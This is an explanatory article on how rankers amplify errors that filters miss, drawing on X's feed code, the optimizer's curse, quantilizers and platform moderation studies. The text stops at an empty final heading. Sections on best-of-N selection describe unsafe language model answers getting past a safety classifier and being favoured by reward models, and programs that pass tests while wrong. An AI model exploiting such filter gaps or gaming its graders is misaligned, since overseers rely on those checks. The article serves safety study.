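# How one AI component's errors are amplified by another that optimizes downstream

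## The parts of a pipeline and the kinds of error they make

A pipeline, or compound AI system, is a series of components, at least one of them an AI model, in which each component works on the output of the one before. Most everyday AI products are pipelines, including social media feeds, advertising platforms, and chatbots that draft several answers and show one. Engineers tend to build and test the components separately. Every component makes some errors, and their effect depends on the rest of the pipeline. If a later component ranks items by a score and keeps only the top ones, and the earlier component's errors happen to score well, those errors make up a larger share of the later component's output than of its input.

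Suppose someone posts a false report that a large bank will freeze withdrawals on Friday. A moderation model scores every new post from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break the platform's rules, and the platform removes posts that score 0.80 or more. This post scores 0.74 and stays up, as do nine other bad posts that day. Most of those nine are dull, and each reaches a few dozen people. But frightened people reply to the bank rumor and forward it. A second model predicts these replies and forwards, and the feed puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top, so a million people see the rumor. It is only one of the ten bad posts that moderation missed that day, but it accounts for nearly all of the harm from them, measured by views.

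### Generators, filters and rankers

Three roles recur in such systems. A generator supplies the candidate items, and may be an AI model writing answers or millions of people writing posts. A filter removes items that it classes as bad, nearly always in two steps. A machine-learning model scores each item, and the system then compares the score with a threshold. The threshold is a policy decision, so a strict platform and a lenient one can use the same model.

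A ranker orders the remaining items by its own score and passes on the top ones. It compares items with each other to fill a fixed number of places, whereas a filter treats each item separately and could in principle let all of them through or none. When thousands of posts compete for a few dozen places, only those with extremely high scores get in.

The ranker's score is a proxy score, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers want. They may want a feed that people are glad to have read, or a correct answer, but nobody can measure either when the system has to choose. So the feed uses predicted reactions, and the answering system uses another model's rating. A proxy can agree well with the real aim on ordinary items and still fail badly on a few unusual ones.

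### Two ways for a filter to be wrong

A filter can let a bad item through or remove a good one. Suppose that 10,000 posts arrive in a day and 100 of them break the rules. With the threshold at 0.80, the filter catches 90 of the 100, so its recall, the share of bad items it catches, is 90%. It also removes 50 harmless posts. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would have stopped the bank rumor. It might also raise recall to 97% and increase the number of harmless posts removed from 50 to 400. Without a better model, a platform can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

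X (formerly Twitter) makes this trade differently for different readers. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code that X published in August 2026, a post goes through 26 fewer checks when the reader follows its author. A spam classifier with high recall also removes more innocent posts, which does little harm when the post comes from a stranger but more when the reader has asked to see that author.

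The terms "false positive" and "false negative" cause confusion when a discussion covers both feeds and language models. In statistics, a "positive" is whatever the classifier is meant to detect. A harm classifier detects harmful items, so a harmful post that gets past it is a false negative. A verifier, the kind of filter that checks a language model's answers, detects correct ones, so a wrong answer that gets past it is a false positive. In both cases a bad item has passed the filter, which is more plainly called a missed error.

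| What happens | Harm classifier (positive = harmful) | Answer verifier (positive = correct) |
|---|---|---|
| A bad item passes (missed error) | False negative | False positive |
| The filter removes a good item | False positive | False negative |

### X's For You feed

X is a convenient real example because it has published much of its pipeline. It released the code for its default feed, For You, in January 2026, as the marketing trade outlet PPC Land reported, and expanded the release in May and August. X (2026) describes the stages in order in its notes to the May version.

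Candidates come from two main sources. A component named Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix, the machine-learning component, searches the rest of the platform. One network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and Phoenix returns the posts whose numbers most closely match the user's. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* puts the combined pool at a few thousand posts.

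Ten filters then run before any scoring. They remove duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, paywalled posts the user cannot open, and anything from a muted or blocked account or containing a muted word. These filters do basic cleanup and apply the user's preferences, but none of them checks for harm.

Next comes the ranker. Phoenix also contains a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, which X adapted from the language model Grok-1. From the user's past reactions it predicts, for each candidate, the probability that this user will like the post, reply to it, share it, follow its author, report it and so on. The May notes list fifteen such reactions, and the August code has about sixty. A weighted sum turns the predictions into one number:

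score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

The blogger read the August release as giving a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20, and a report −234. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability of a reaction, not a count of past reactions. Reports are so rare that their weight has to be very large to have any effect.

Suppose, with made-up probabilities, that the model predicts a user has a 10% chance of liking the bank rumor, 4% of replying, 1% of copying its link and 0.05% of reporting it. The rumor's score is then 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.117, or about 0.33. A holiday photograph with chances of 15%, 1%, 0.2% and 0.005% scores 0.075 + 0.05 + 0.04 − 0.012, or about 0.15. The rumor scores more than twice as high, although the model predicts the user is ten times as likely to report it. The negative weights do offer some protection, since a predicted report probability of about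 0.13% would lower the rumor's score to the photograph's. But they work only against posts that readers recognize as bad, and a convincing falsehood draws few reports. No term in the sum measures whether a post is true. Because the terms are added, many likes can also make up for missing replies. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) connects this property with the reach of low-credibility posts.

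After computing the sum, the system adjusts it in several ways. For example, it reduces the score of a second post by the same author to 62.5% of its original value, and the scores of posts from strangers to 75%. It then selects the top 50 posts.

The check for harm comes last. X describes a visibility filter that removes deleted posts, spam, violence and gore. In the early 2026 code, according to codepointer's newsletter article *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, the feed requests a verdict from a separate visibility service, which is stricter with accounts the user does not follow. About 35 posts reach the screen, and the other 15 are spares to replace any that are removed. Ads go in afterwards, and the August code also separates posts that are "brand-safe" from those that are not, so a post can be fit to show the reader but not to appear next to an ad.

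So X ranks first and filters for harm second, the reverse of the order in the bank example. The order makes almost no difference to a harmful post that the filter misses, because the post is ranked by its predicted reactions either way. If the filter classifies a post the same way whenever it runs, removing the flagged posts from the top 50 and showing the best 35 of the rest produces nearly the same feed as removing all flagged posts at the start and ranking what is left. The feeds differ only when the filter removes more than 15 of the 50, or when a flagged post affects the scores of other posts, as it can through the rule on repeated authors.

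Reading the code cannot establish how often the filter misses, because that depends on the posts people write. For a long time outsiders could not see the settings either. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the 2025 version of a separate, older repository, tracing each decision back from the finished timeline. It found 13 points at which the running pipeline depended on a model, service, label list or value that X had not released, and the parts that decide filtering and ranking were among the hardest to inspect. The August 2026 release narrowed that gap. It added the weights and the systems that filter out rule-breaking content, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders still cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes, a limit of such releases that Bekavac and Mayer also note.

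### Advertising and language models

In an advertising system, the generators are the advertisers. The filter is ad review, which uses mostly automated classifiers, backed by some human reviewers, to reject ads for frauds and banned products. The ranker is an auction that runs each time an ad space becomes available. In a common design, it multiplies the amount an advertiser will pay for a click by the predicted probability of a click. A $2 bid with a 1% chance of a click is worth two cents to the platform, and a $1 bid with a 3% chance is worth three, so the lower bid wins. A fraudulent ad that gets through review can do well on both factors. The advertiser can attract clicks by promising returns that no honest product offers, and one who never ships anything keeps more of each sale to spend on bids.

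In a language model pipeline, the generator is the model, which can produce many different answers to one question because its output is partly random. Suppose it writes sixteen versions of a program. A checker runs each version against a set of tests and discards those that fail. A ranker then picks one of the remaining versions, often using scores from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people will rate highly. The missed error here is a program that passes every test but is still wrong, perhaps because no test covered the case where it fails.

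Some systems merge the last two roles, using a single verifier's score both to reject poor answers and to choose the final one. If the verifier overrates a wrong answer, the same mistake gets that answer past the threshold and raises its rank. On X, by contrast, a harmful post has to get past one model's filter and then, for separate reasons, be ranked highly by another.

### Accumulation, propagation and amplification

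People often say that errors "compound" in a pipeline, and the word covers three different things.

Errors accumulate when each step adds its own. If a task takes four steps, each of which succeeds 90% of the time independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

or about 66%. The independence matters. If all four steps failed on the same difficult cases, the whole would still succeed 90% of the time, and if no two ever failed on the same case, it would succeed only 60% of the time. No step in this calculation has any tendency to pick out another step's mistakes. A long chain of fairly reliable steps is enough to produce a poor result.

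Errors propagate when a later step passes them on. If a speech recognizer turns "fifteen milligrams" into "fifty milligrams" and a translation program correctly translates "fifty" into Spanish, the dose is still wrong. In a feed, a ranker that chose posts at random would only propagate the filter's misses. In the example with 10,000 posts, filtering leaves 9,860, of which 10 (about 0.1%) are bad, and a random choice of 35 would also be about 0.1% bad on average.

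A later step amplifies errors when it selects them at a higher rate than other items. If one of the 35 posts in a user's feed is among the ten bad posts the filter missed, the share of bad posts has risen from 0.1% to 2.9%. The amplification factor, the share after selection divided by the share before it, is about 28. The ranker created no bad posts, and the filter's recall is still 90%. A ranker can also reduce the share of bad posts if it tends to give the missed ones low scores, which is the purpose of X's negative weights for blocks and reports.

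One pipeline can do all three at once. Suppose the mistranscribed dose goes to a model that writes five summaries of the consultation. Three repeat the fifty milligrams, and two leave the figure out. One of the five also gets the patient's age wrong, which is a new error. A ranker then picks the summary with the most specific detail, which rules out the two that omitted the dose. The doctor is therefore certain to receive a summary with the wrong dose, although only three of the five contained it.

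## How selection multiplies the errors a filter has missed

Simple formulas describe how a filter and then a ranker change the share of bad items. With plausible numbers, the ranker can raise that share almost back to its level before filtering.

### What the filter leaves behind

The share of bad items that remains after filtering depends on the base rate p (the share of bad items that arrive), the recall R, and the false positive rate f, which for a harm classifier is the share of good items it wrongly removes. Out of everything that arrives, a fraction p(1 − R) is bad and survives, and a fraction (1 − p)(1 − f) is good and survives. Therefore

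bad share after the filter = p(1 − R) / [p(1 − R) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

For example, a platform might receive 1,000,000 posts in a day, of which 0.3%, or 3,000, are harmful. Its filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The filter catches 2,700 harmful posts and misses 300. It also removes 9,970 of the 997,000 harmless posts, leaving 987,030 harmless ones. Of the 987,330 posts that remain, 300, or 0.03%, are harmful, which is a tenth of the original share.

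In this calculation, the filter's recall affects the harmful share far more than its false positive rate does. The false positive rate matters a great deal to the people whose posts disappear, but if it were 10% instead of 1%, the harmful share would still be about 0.03%. It would be very slightly higher, because removing good posts leaves the missed harmful ones in a smaller pool.

### The ceiling on amplification

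The amplification factor A (the bad share after selection divided by the bad share before it) is at most 1/q for any ranker that keeps a fraction q of the candidates. Suppose there are n candidates and a fraction b of them are bad. The ranker selects qn items, of which at most bn can be bad, so the bad share after selection is at most bn/qn, or b/q. Dividing this by b, the share before selection, gives the limit of 1/q. A ranker that keeps the top 1% can therefore multiply the bad share by at most 100.

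A ranker reaches this limit only if it selects every bad item. In the earlier example of a feed that shows 35 of 9,860 surviving posts, the limit is about 282, and the feed would reach it only by showing all ten missed posts instead of one. A also cannot exceed 1/b, because at most 100% of the selected items can be bad. This second limit matters when bad items are common.

The corresponding limit for best-of-N, in which a system generates N answers and returns the highest-scoring one, is N. The returned answer can be bad only if at least one of the N is. If each answer is bad with probability b, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − b)^N, which is never more than Nb. With b at 1% and N at 16, the chance of returning a bad answer is at most 14.9%, about 15 times the original 1%.

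*BOND* (2024), which presents a way to train a model to imitate best-of-N, derives the exact chance that the procedure returns any particular answer. When no two answers tie, the result is simple. The answer can appear in any of N positions, and the other N − 1 answers must all score lower, so its probability grows by a factor of

N × F^(N − 1)

where F is the chance that a random answer scores lower. With N at 16, an answer at the 99th percentile of scores becomes 13.8 times as likely as in a single draw. An answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, and one in the middle almost vanishes. Only answers that beat about 83% of the others gain at all. A bad answer comes near the ceiling, then, if its score is close to the best the model can produce.

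Selection can multiply a filter's missed errors even when both the filter and the ranker are very accurate on average. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) construct a case with two possible answers. The unsafe one is rare, passes the filter and always outscores the safe one. If each draw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the unsafe answer, best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time and best-of-3,000 returns it 95% of the time. Making the unsafe answer rarer shrinks the average error of both components toward zero, but a proportionally larger N makes the failure likely again.

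When a pipeline selects in several rounds, the ceilings multiply. A retrieval step that keeps 1% of posts, followed by a ranker that keeps 1% of those, has a combined ceiling of 10,000, the same as a single step that keeps one post in 10,000.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proved a closely related bound in 2015 while working on a different problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. The worry was that an AI system that always takes the highest-scoring action will find strange actions that its designers forgot to penalize. Taylor proposed a quantilizer, which starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might plausibly take, and picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction q of them. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), picking from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as acting on the base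 distribution, and picking from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much.

The proof generalizes the argument about feeds. Choosing at random from the top fraction q multiplies the probability of any one action by at most 1/q. It therefore multiplies the expected harm by at most 1/q, as long as harm is never negative. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is, and it applies when harms vary widely in size as well as when actions are simply good or bad.

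The bound helps only if the base distribution is already fairly safe. *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 forum post by Ryan Carey, justifies that assumption on the grounds that people may forget to list some failures when they write down a goal, but should not forget the ones they often commit themselves. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. Repetition causes the same problem as several rounds of selection. If two choices can each raise the probability of a harmful action by a factor of 10, together they can raise the probability of a harm that requires both actions by a factor of 100.

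In a later post, *Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor connected the idea to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. A paperclip factory's output usually tracks its value to its owner, but a factory with an extremely high output is probably doing something the owner would hate. A strict ranker takes all its items from the top of the score range, where a proxy score is least trustworthy.

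Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, apply the same bound to language models. Their variant of best-of-N draws N answers and returns a random one from the top N/M. With 1,000 answers and M set at 10, it chooses among the best 100, so selection can multiply the frequency of an error by at most about 10 instead of 1,000. Drawing more answers doesn't raise this limit if M stays the same.

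### When scores follow a bell curve

A ceiling describes the worst case, in which the bad items outscore the good ones without exception. A more typical estimate needs an assumption about how the scores vary. The usual one is that good items' scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that bad items' scores follow the same curve moved up by δ standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures spread; about two thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its average.)

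Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If bad items are rare, the good ones determine the cut-off for the top fraction q almost entirely, so the cut-off is the value z for which 1 − Φ(z) = q. For the top 1%, z is 2.33. A good item has to be 2.33 standard deviations above its group's average to get in. A bad item has a head start of δ, so it has to be only z − δ above the average of its own group. The fraction of bad items that get in is 1 − Φ(z − δ), and dividing by the overall fraction gives

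A ≈ [1 − Φ(z − δ)] / q

When q is 1% and δ is 1, a bad item must score at least 1.33 standard deviations above the average for bad items to be selected, and 9.2% of them do. Only 1% of all items are selected, so selection multiplies the share of bad items by 9.2.

| Fraction shown (q) | Cut-off (z) | A if δ = 0 | A if δ = 0.5 | A if δ = 1 | Ceiling (1/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 1 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 100 |
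| 0.1% | 3.09 | 1 | 4.8 | 18 | 1,000 |

With a δ of 1, a randomly chosen harmless post still scores higher than a randomly chosen harmful one about a quarter of the time. The two curves overlap heavily near the average but much less far to the right, and a strict ranker shows only posts from that part. This is why the factor roughly doubles, from 9.2 to 18, when the ranker shows the top 0.1% instead of the top 1%, even though the posts themselves have not changed.

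Suppose the platform with a million posts ranks those its filter left and shows the top 1%, or 9,873 posts. Suppose also that harmful posts score one standard deviation higher than harmless ones, whether or not the filter catches them. Of the 300 harmful posts the filter missed, 9.2%, or about 28, are shown. The filter cut the harmful share from 0.3% to 0.03%, but the ranker raises it to 0.28% among the posts people see.

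The filter still cuts the share of harmful posts in the feed by a factor of about ten. Without it, the same ranker would have had all 3,000 harmful posts to choose from, and about 2.7% of the posts it showed would have been harmful, or one in 37 instead of one in 356. But the feed still has a higher share of harmful posts than the pool that survives the filter, where only one in 3,300 is harmful. To bring the feed down to that level with this ranker, the filter's recall would have to rise from 90% to about 98.9%.

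### When the most appealing posts are the hardest to catch

The discussion so far has assumed that the filter catches dull and engaging harmful posts equally well, but there is no reason to expect this in general. A crude scam that thousands of accounts copy word for word is easy for a classifier to recognize and for readers to ignore. A false rumor that reads like a news report may fool both the classifier and readers.

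Suppose that 2,700 of the 3,000 harmful posts are dull, with δ at 0, and the filter catches 97% of them. The other 300 are engaging, with δ at 1.5, and the filter catches only 27% of them. It still misses 300 harmful posts in total, so its recall is still 90%. The ranker again shows the top 1%.

| Harmful posts | Number | Filter catches | Filter misses | Shown without filter | Shown with filter |
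|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull (δ = 0) | 2,700 | 2,619 | 81 | 27 | 1 |
| Engaging (δ = 1.5) | 300 | 81 | 219 | 61 | 45 |
| All | 3,000 | 2,700 | 300 | 88 | 46 |

Most harmful posts here have no advantage in the ranking, so without a filter the feed would contain only 88 of them, compared with 273 in the first example. With the filter it contains more, 46 compared with 28, because the missed posts are now mostly the ones the ranker favors.

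Recall cannot register this difference, because it counts each post once. Exposure-weighted recall counts views instead. It is the share of views of bad items that the filter prevents, compared with the same ranker running without the filter:

exposure-weighted recall = 1 − (views of bad items with the filter / views of bad items without it)

If every post in the feed gets the same number of views, the figure is 1 − 28/273, or about 90%, in the first example, where the filter's misses had nothing to do with appeal, and 1 − 46/88, or about 48%, in the second. Only the first matches ordinary recall. Two filters with identical recall can therefore differ by a factor of about five in the share of harmful views they let through. Platforms that publish the share of views going to rule-breaking posts also measure exposure rather than the number of posts.

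The choice of measure can also change which improvements a team makes to a filter. Suppose engineers could get the second filter to catch 81 more posts. Catching the 81 dull posts it still misses would raise recall to 92.7%, but exposure-weighted recall only from 48% to 49%. Catching 81 engaging posts instead would raise recall to the same 92.7% and exposure-weighted recall to 67%. A team that judges its work by recall alone has no reason to prefer the second option, and may well prefer the first because dull posts are easier to catch.

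### The optimizer's curse

In these examples, δ is an assumption about the posts. Errors also rise to the top for a more general reason when the ranker's score is an estimate of quality, as a reward model's is. A high score can come from high quality or from an overestimate, and choosing the highest score favors both.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Their basic example, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each one with a random error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average, so an analyst who picks the option with the highest estimate will probably be disappointed. The effect grows with the number of options. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's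 AI textbook, quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the average overestimate with 30 options is about two standard deviations.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options really differ in value, but it does not disappear. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports that when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is still 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. The original paper gave the overestimate as 0.22 because of an error in its simulation.

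In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) trace this idea back through work on managers' disappointment with their own decisions to studies of auctions in the early 1970s. When several companies bid for something whose value none of them knows, the winner tends to be the one that overestimated it most.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that combines each estimate with prior knowledge of how much the options are likely to differ. In the simplest version, every score moves toward the average. If true quality and estimation error vary equally, half of any score's lead over the average is probably error, and the adjustment removes that half. The adjusted scores then don't overstate, on average, how good the selected items are. But if the adjustment shrinks every score in the same proportion, the order stays the same,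 so the ranker picks the same items and the amplification factor does not change.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) draws a similar distinction, between overestimating the winner and picking the wrong one, for companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the one that did best. A method that helps with the first problem may not help with the second. In the paper's simulations, statistical corrections often gave better forecasts of how the winner would perform, but taking the version with the highest measured average worked best for choosing the winner.

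The Bayesian adjustment can change the ranking when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1. One answer scores 3 points above average on a measurement with an error variance of 4, and another scores 2 points above average with an error variance of 1. The best estimate of true quality is 3 × 1/5, or 0.6 points above average, for the first answer and 2 × 1/2, or 1.0, for the second, so the lower-scoring answer is the better choice. A system can make this correction only if it can identify which scores are unreliable, and a missed error is often an item that its models got wrong with no sign of uncertainty.

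More data and better average accuracy do not necessarily solve the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates a program that assigns refugees to cities so that more of them find work. In the simulation, no method of assignment could beat a random one. The paper then applies a common procedure, which fits a model to past outcomes, lets an optimizer choose the assignments with the best predicted outcomes, and uses predictions to estimate the improvement. This procedure estimated gains of around 60%, all of them spurious. Of 55 relevant papers in *Management Science*, 53 had relied on this kind of evaluation.

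One safeguard is to train a second model on separate data and use it to check the first model's choices. This works when the first model's errors are random, because the second model will not repeat them. It can fail when the errors are systematic, because two models of the same type tend to go wrong in the same unusual cases. For instance, both may make cautious predictions where data are scarce. The optimizer then selects the cases where such a shared bias looks like a gain.

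### When selection leaves errors alone, or removes them

The factor by which selection multiplies the bad share is exactly one when δ is zero and less than one when δ is negative. With a negative δ, the ranker acts as a second filter, and strict selection lowers the bad share for the same reason that a positive δ makes strict selection raise it. Selecting the top 1% reduces the bad share to about a quarter of its previous value when δ is −0.5, and to less than a twentieth when δ is −1.

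In one experiment, Wachi and colleagues found that selection raised the share of unsafe answers with one reward model and lowered it with another. They took 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests and had a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write 256 answers to each. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, filtered the answers, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. The researchers used another classifier, from the HarmBench safety benchmark, as a stand-in for the truth. When the system drew one answer per prompt, 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe by that standard. When it drew 256 and returned the one Beaver ranked highest, 13.4% were unsafe, an amplification factor of about 1.5. When the researchers replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the same answers and filter decisions, the unsafe share was 6.8%, a factor of about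 0.75.

The ranker must explain the reversal, since nothing else differed. The researchers confirmed this by separating two ways for an unsafe answer to win. In 1.6% of cases under either reward model, every answer that passed the filter was unsafe, so the ranker had no safe option. Unsafe answers that beat the best safe one made up 11.7% of all returned answers with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. The factor of 1.5 is also far below the maximum possible, which was 11 because 9.1% of answers were unsafe to begin with.

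The average score of bad items is not always a reliable guide to the direction of the effect, because their scores may also be more spread out. If the bad items' standard deviation is s times that of the good ones, the formula becomes

A ≈ [1 − Φ((z − δ)/s)] / q

Suppose bad items score half a standard deviation lower on average than good items (δ = −0.5), with 1.5 times the spread (s = 1.5). A ranker that keeps the top 50% multiplies the share of bad items by about 0.7. Keeping the top 1% triples their share, and keeping the top 0.1% multiplies it by about eight. Testing such a ranker under mild selection would give a reassuring result that does not hold under strict selection.

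In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, the effect is much larger. Safe answers make up 39% of the candidates and have an average score of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Unsafe answers that pass the filter make up 1% and average only 0.2, but with a standard deviation of 1. The filter correctly rejects the other 60%. About 2% of returned answers are unsafe with a single draw, and 99.96% are unsafe with 8,192 draws. The difference in spread explains this result. A score of 1.8 is five standard deviations above average for a safe answer, and the expected number of safe answers that high in 8,192 draws is less than one in a thousand. The same score is only 1.6 standard deviations above average for an unsafe answer, and on average four or five will exceed it, so the ranker almost always picks an unsafe answer despite their lower average.

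These models simplify real pipelines in ways that change the size of the effect. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, and if extreme scores are more common among bad items, the factor can get much closer to its ceiling. A social platform ranks posts separately for each user rather than showing everyone the same top 1%, so a post that few people find interesting may still reach nearly all of those few. Views are also very unequal within a feed, and a post that reaches a million people has passed a stricter selection than "top 1%" suggests.

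The calculations also treat the candidates as fixed. Wachi and colleagues state the same limit for their theory, which covers a system that draws answers independently from a model, filters them once and then ranks them. It does not cover a system that revises its answers to raise their scores or, by the same reasoning, a scammer who studies which posts get through and writes more like them. In both cases the bad items' advantage, δ, can grow over time.

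## Engagement ranking of harmful posts that moderation missed

An engagement ranker amplifies the harmful posts a filter has missed only if those posts tend to score higher than harmless ones (a positive δ in the bell-curve model). Outside researchers cannot see a platform's scores, so they look for indirect evidence in the reactions posts receive and in the differences between ranked and chronological feeds. Some kinds of harmful posts draw far more engagement than comparable harmless ones, while others draw the same amount or slightly less.

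### The borderline pattern at Facebook

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, published a note on content moderation, which Facebook (2020) later sent to Dutch officials. He wrote that the company's research had found that, on average, people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". The pattern held for almost every category of content, including sexually suggestive photographs without nudity and offensive posts that did not meet the definition of hate speech.

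If this is right, many of the harmful posts that moderation misses have an advantage in the ranking, because a classifier with a threshold tends to miss posts, like the bank rumor, that closely resemble acceptable ones. But Zuckerberg was describing permitted posts that approach the line, and the missed posts have crossed it. A post can also escape a classifier for reasons unrelated to being borderline, such as a misspelled slur.

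Zuckerberg argued that stricter rules would not solve the problem, because engagement rose near the line wherever Facebook drew it. People may react more to provocative posts, in which case a stricter rule would remove the most engaging ones and leave a milder set. Or closeness to the line may itself attract people, in which case a stricter rule would gain nothing. Facebook responded by training classifiers to recognize borderline posts and showing those posts to fewer people. This lowers δ but doesn't change the filter's recall.

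Zuckerberg gave no figures and did not describe the research, so the pattern rests on the company's word.

### One day of hate speech on Twitter

The most detailed outside evidence on what a filter misses comes from Twitter shortly before Elon Musk bought it. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used an earlier project's collection of all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022, each captured about ten minutes after it appeared. They sampled 540,000 original tweets from that collection, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three native speakers compared each sampled tweet with Twitter's hateful conduct policy.

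For each language and country, the researchers drew two samples of tweets. The first was a random sample of 30,000, which represents what people post. The second sample, of 15,000, comes closer to what people see, because a tweet's chance of selection was proportional to its early engagement. Early engagement means the likes, replies, retweets and quotes a tweet had received when the earlier project collected it.

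On average across the eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or about 225,000 a day in total. Five months later, 80% of the 706 hateful tweets in the random language samples were still online. The missing 20% overstates Twitter's enforcement, because some users delete their own tweets. Account suspensions, which are certainly Twitter's doing, explain only 8.6 of those 20 percentage points.

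Harmless tweets disappear too, so the researchers also compared hateful tweets with similar neutral ones. Hateful tweets were between 0.2 and 2.8 percentage points more likely to have disappeared, depending on the statistical controls. For scams the difference was 29 points, and for adult content it was 17. Twitter could evidently find and remove some kinds of forbidden posts, but hateful tweets were barely more likely to be removed than neutral ones.

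Musk took over during the five months, but Tonneau and colleagues attribute the results mainly to the earlier moderation team, which stayed in place for about the first month. Their estimates did not change when they left out accounts Musk had reinstated.

Hateful tweets with more engagement were not removed more often, and may have been removed less often. In the language samples, each roughly 2.7-fold increase in early engagement was associated with a removal rate about 2 percentage points lower for hateful tweets and about 2 points higher for other tweets. The difference between these trends was statistically significant. In the country samples, the removal rate for hateful tweets stayed about the same as engagement increased.

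Exposure-weighted recall is the share of harmful views that a filter prevents. If removals are immediate and unrelated to engagement, it equals ordinary recall, which here was at most 20%. Removals that take weeks prevent far fewer views, because most of a tweet's readers have already seen it by then. Exposure-weighted recall was therefore probably well below 20%.

The audit does not show that hateful tweets are generally more engaging. Among tweets with at least some early engagement, hateful ones drew about 16% less than comparable tweets in the language samples, and there was no clear difference in the country samples. Violent hate appeared to draw more, but there were too few examples to be sure. But scam tweets had about five times the early engagement of comparable tweets in the language samples and about twice as much in the country samples, although some of that engagement may have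 come from automated accounts.

These figures are an imperfect guide to δ, because Twitter's own ranking had already influenced who saw each tweet in its first ten minutes. They are also averages, and engagement with hate is extremely uneven. Two thirds of the hateful tweets had no early engagement, while the top 11% received 80% of the total. As with the ten missed posts in the bank example, a few tweets did nearly all the harm. A ranker can spread those few widely even if the average hateful tweet has no advantage.

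### Choosing which posts people review

Twitter's low removal rate could reflect the limits of automated detection, so Tonneau and colleagues tested whether classifiers could have done better. None could safely have removed tweets on its own. Perspective, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity, performed best in every language, but no threshold let it catch a high share of hateful tweets with few wrongful removals. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model since surpassed by newer ones, caught most of the hateful tweets but also flagged a great many acceptable ones. Many of the false alarms used crude or aggressive language without attacking a protected group.

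Yet the classifiers ranked tweets well. About half of all hateful tweets fell in the top 3.2% of scores. Both results hold because hateful tweets are so rare. Of 100,000 tweets, about 290 are hateful, and the 3,200 with the highest scores include about 145 of them. Deleting all 3,200 would remove 21 acceptable tweets for every hateful one. But selection here concentrates bad items on purpose to help reviewers, who would find hateful tweets among the 3,200 about 16 times as often as if they read tweets at random.

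The researchers then simulated a system in which people review the tweets with the highest priority. The priority score takes account of reach as well as content:

priority = hatefulness score × log(1 + early engagement)

A tweet with a hatefulness score of 0.9 and two reactions has a priority of 0.99. One with a score of 0.5 and 200 reactions has a priority of 2.65, so reviewers see it first. The logarithm stops a few viral tweets from crowding out the rest.

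The researchers estimated the number of reviewers by assuming that 31% of the staff the company reported in 2023 dealt with hate speech, in line with hate speech's share of manual moderation decisions. With that many reviewers, review would have prevented an average of 24.5% of early engagement with hateful tweets across the six languages with staffing figures. Exposure would have fallen meaningfully in English, French and German but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

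The 24.5% is an estimate of exposure-weighted recall, using early engagement in place of views. It is optimistic in that the simulation assumes reviewers always decide correctly and act before anyone else sees the tweet. But the simulation also assigns three reviewers to every tweet, which makes the estimate conservative, since the same staff could cover three times as many tweets with one reviewer each.

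The simulation also compared the cost of preventing 80% of exposure with the cost of reviewing 80% of hateful tweets.

| Target | Reviewers, all eight languages | Cost in English | Cost in German | Cost in all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of early engagement with hate | 21,665 | 1.3% of revenue | $20.7 million | 7.9% of revenue |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 26,654 | 8.2% of revenue | $13.6 million | 16.6% of revenue |

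Overall, meeting the exposure target costs about half as much, because reviewers can ignore the many hateful tweets that nobody reacts to. German is an exception, possibly because the two rows come from different samples. The costs are annual and the revenue is Twitter's for 2021. Judging a filter by the number of hateful tweets it catches would, in most cases, cost a platform more and prevent less harm.

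### When likes stand in for replies

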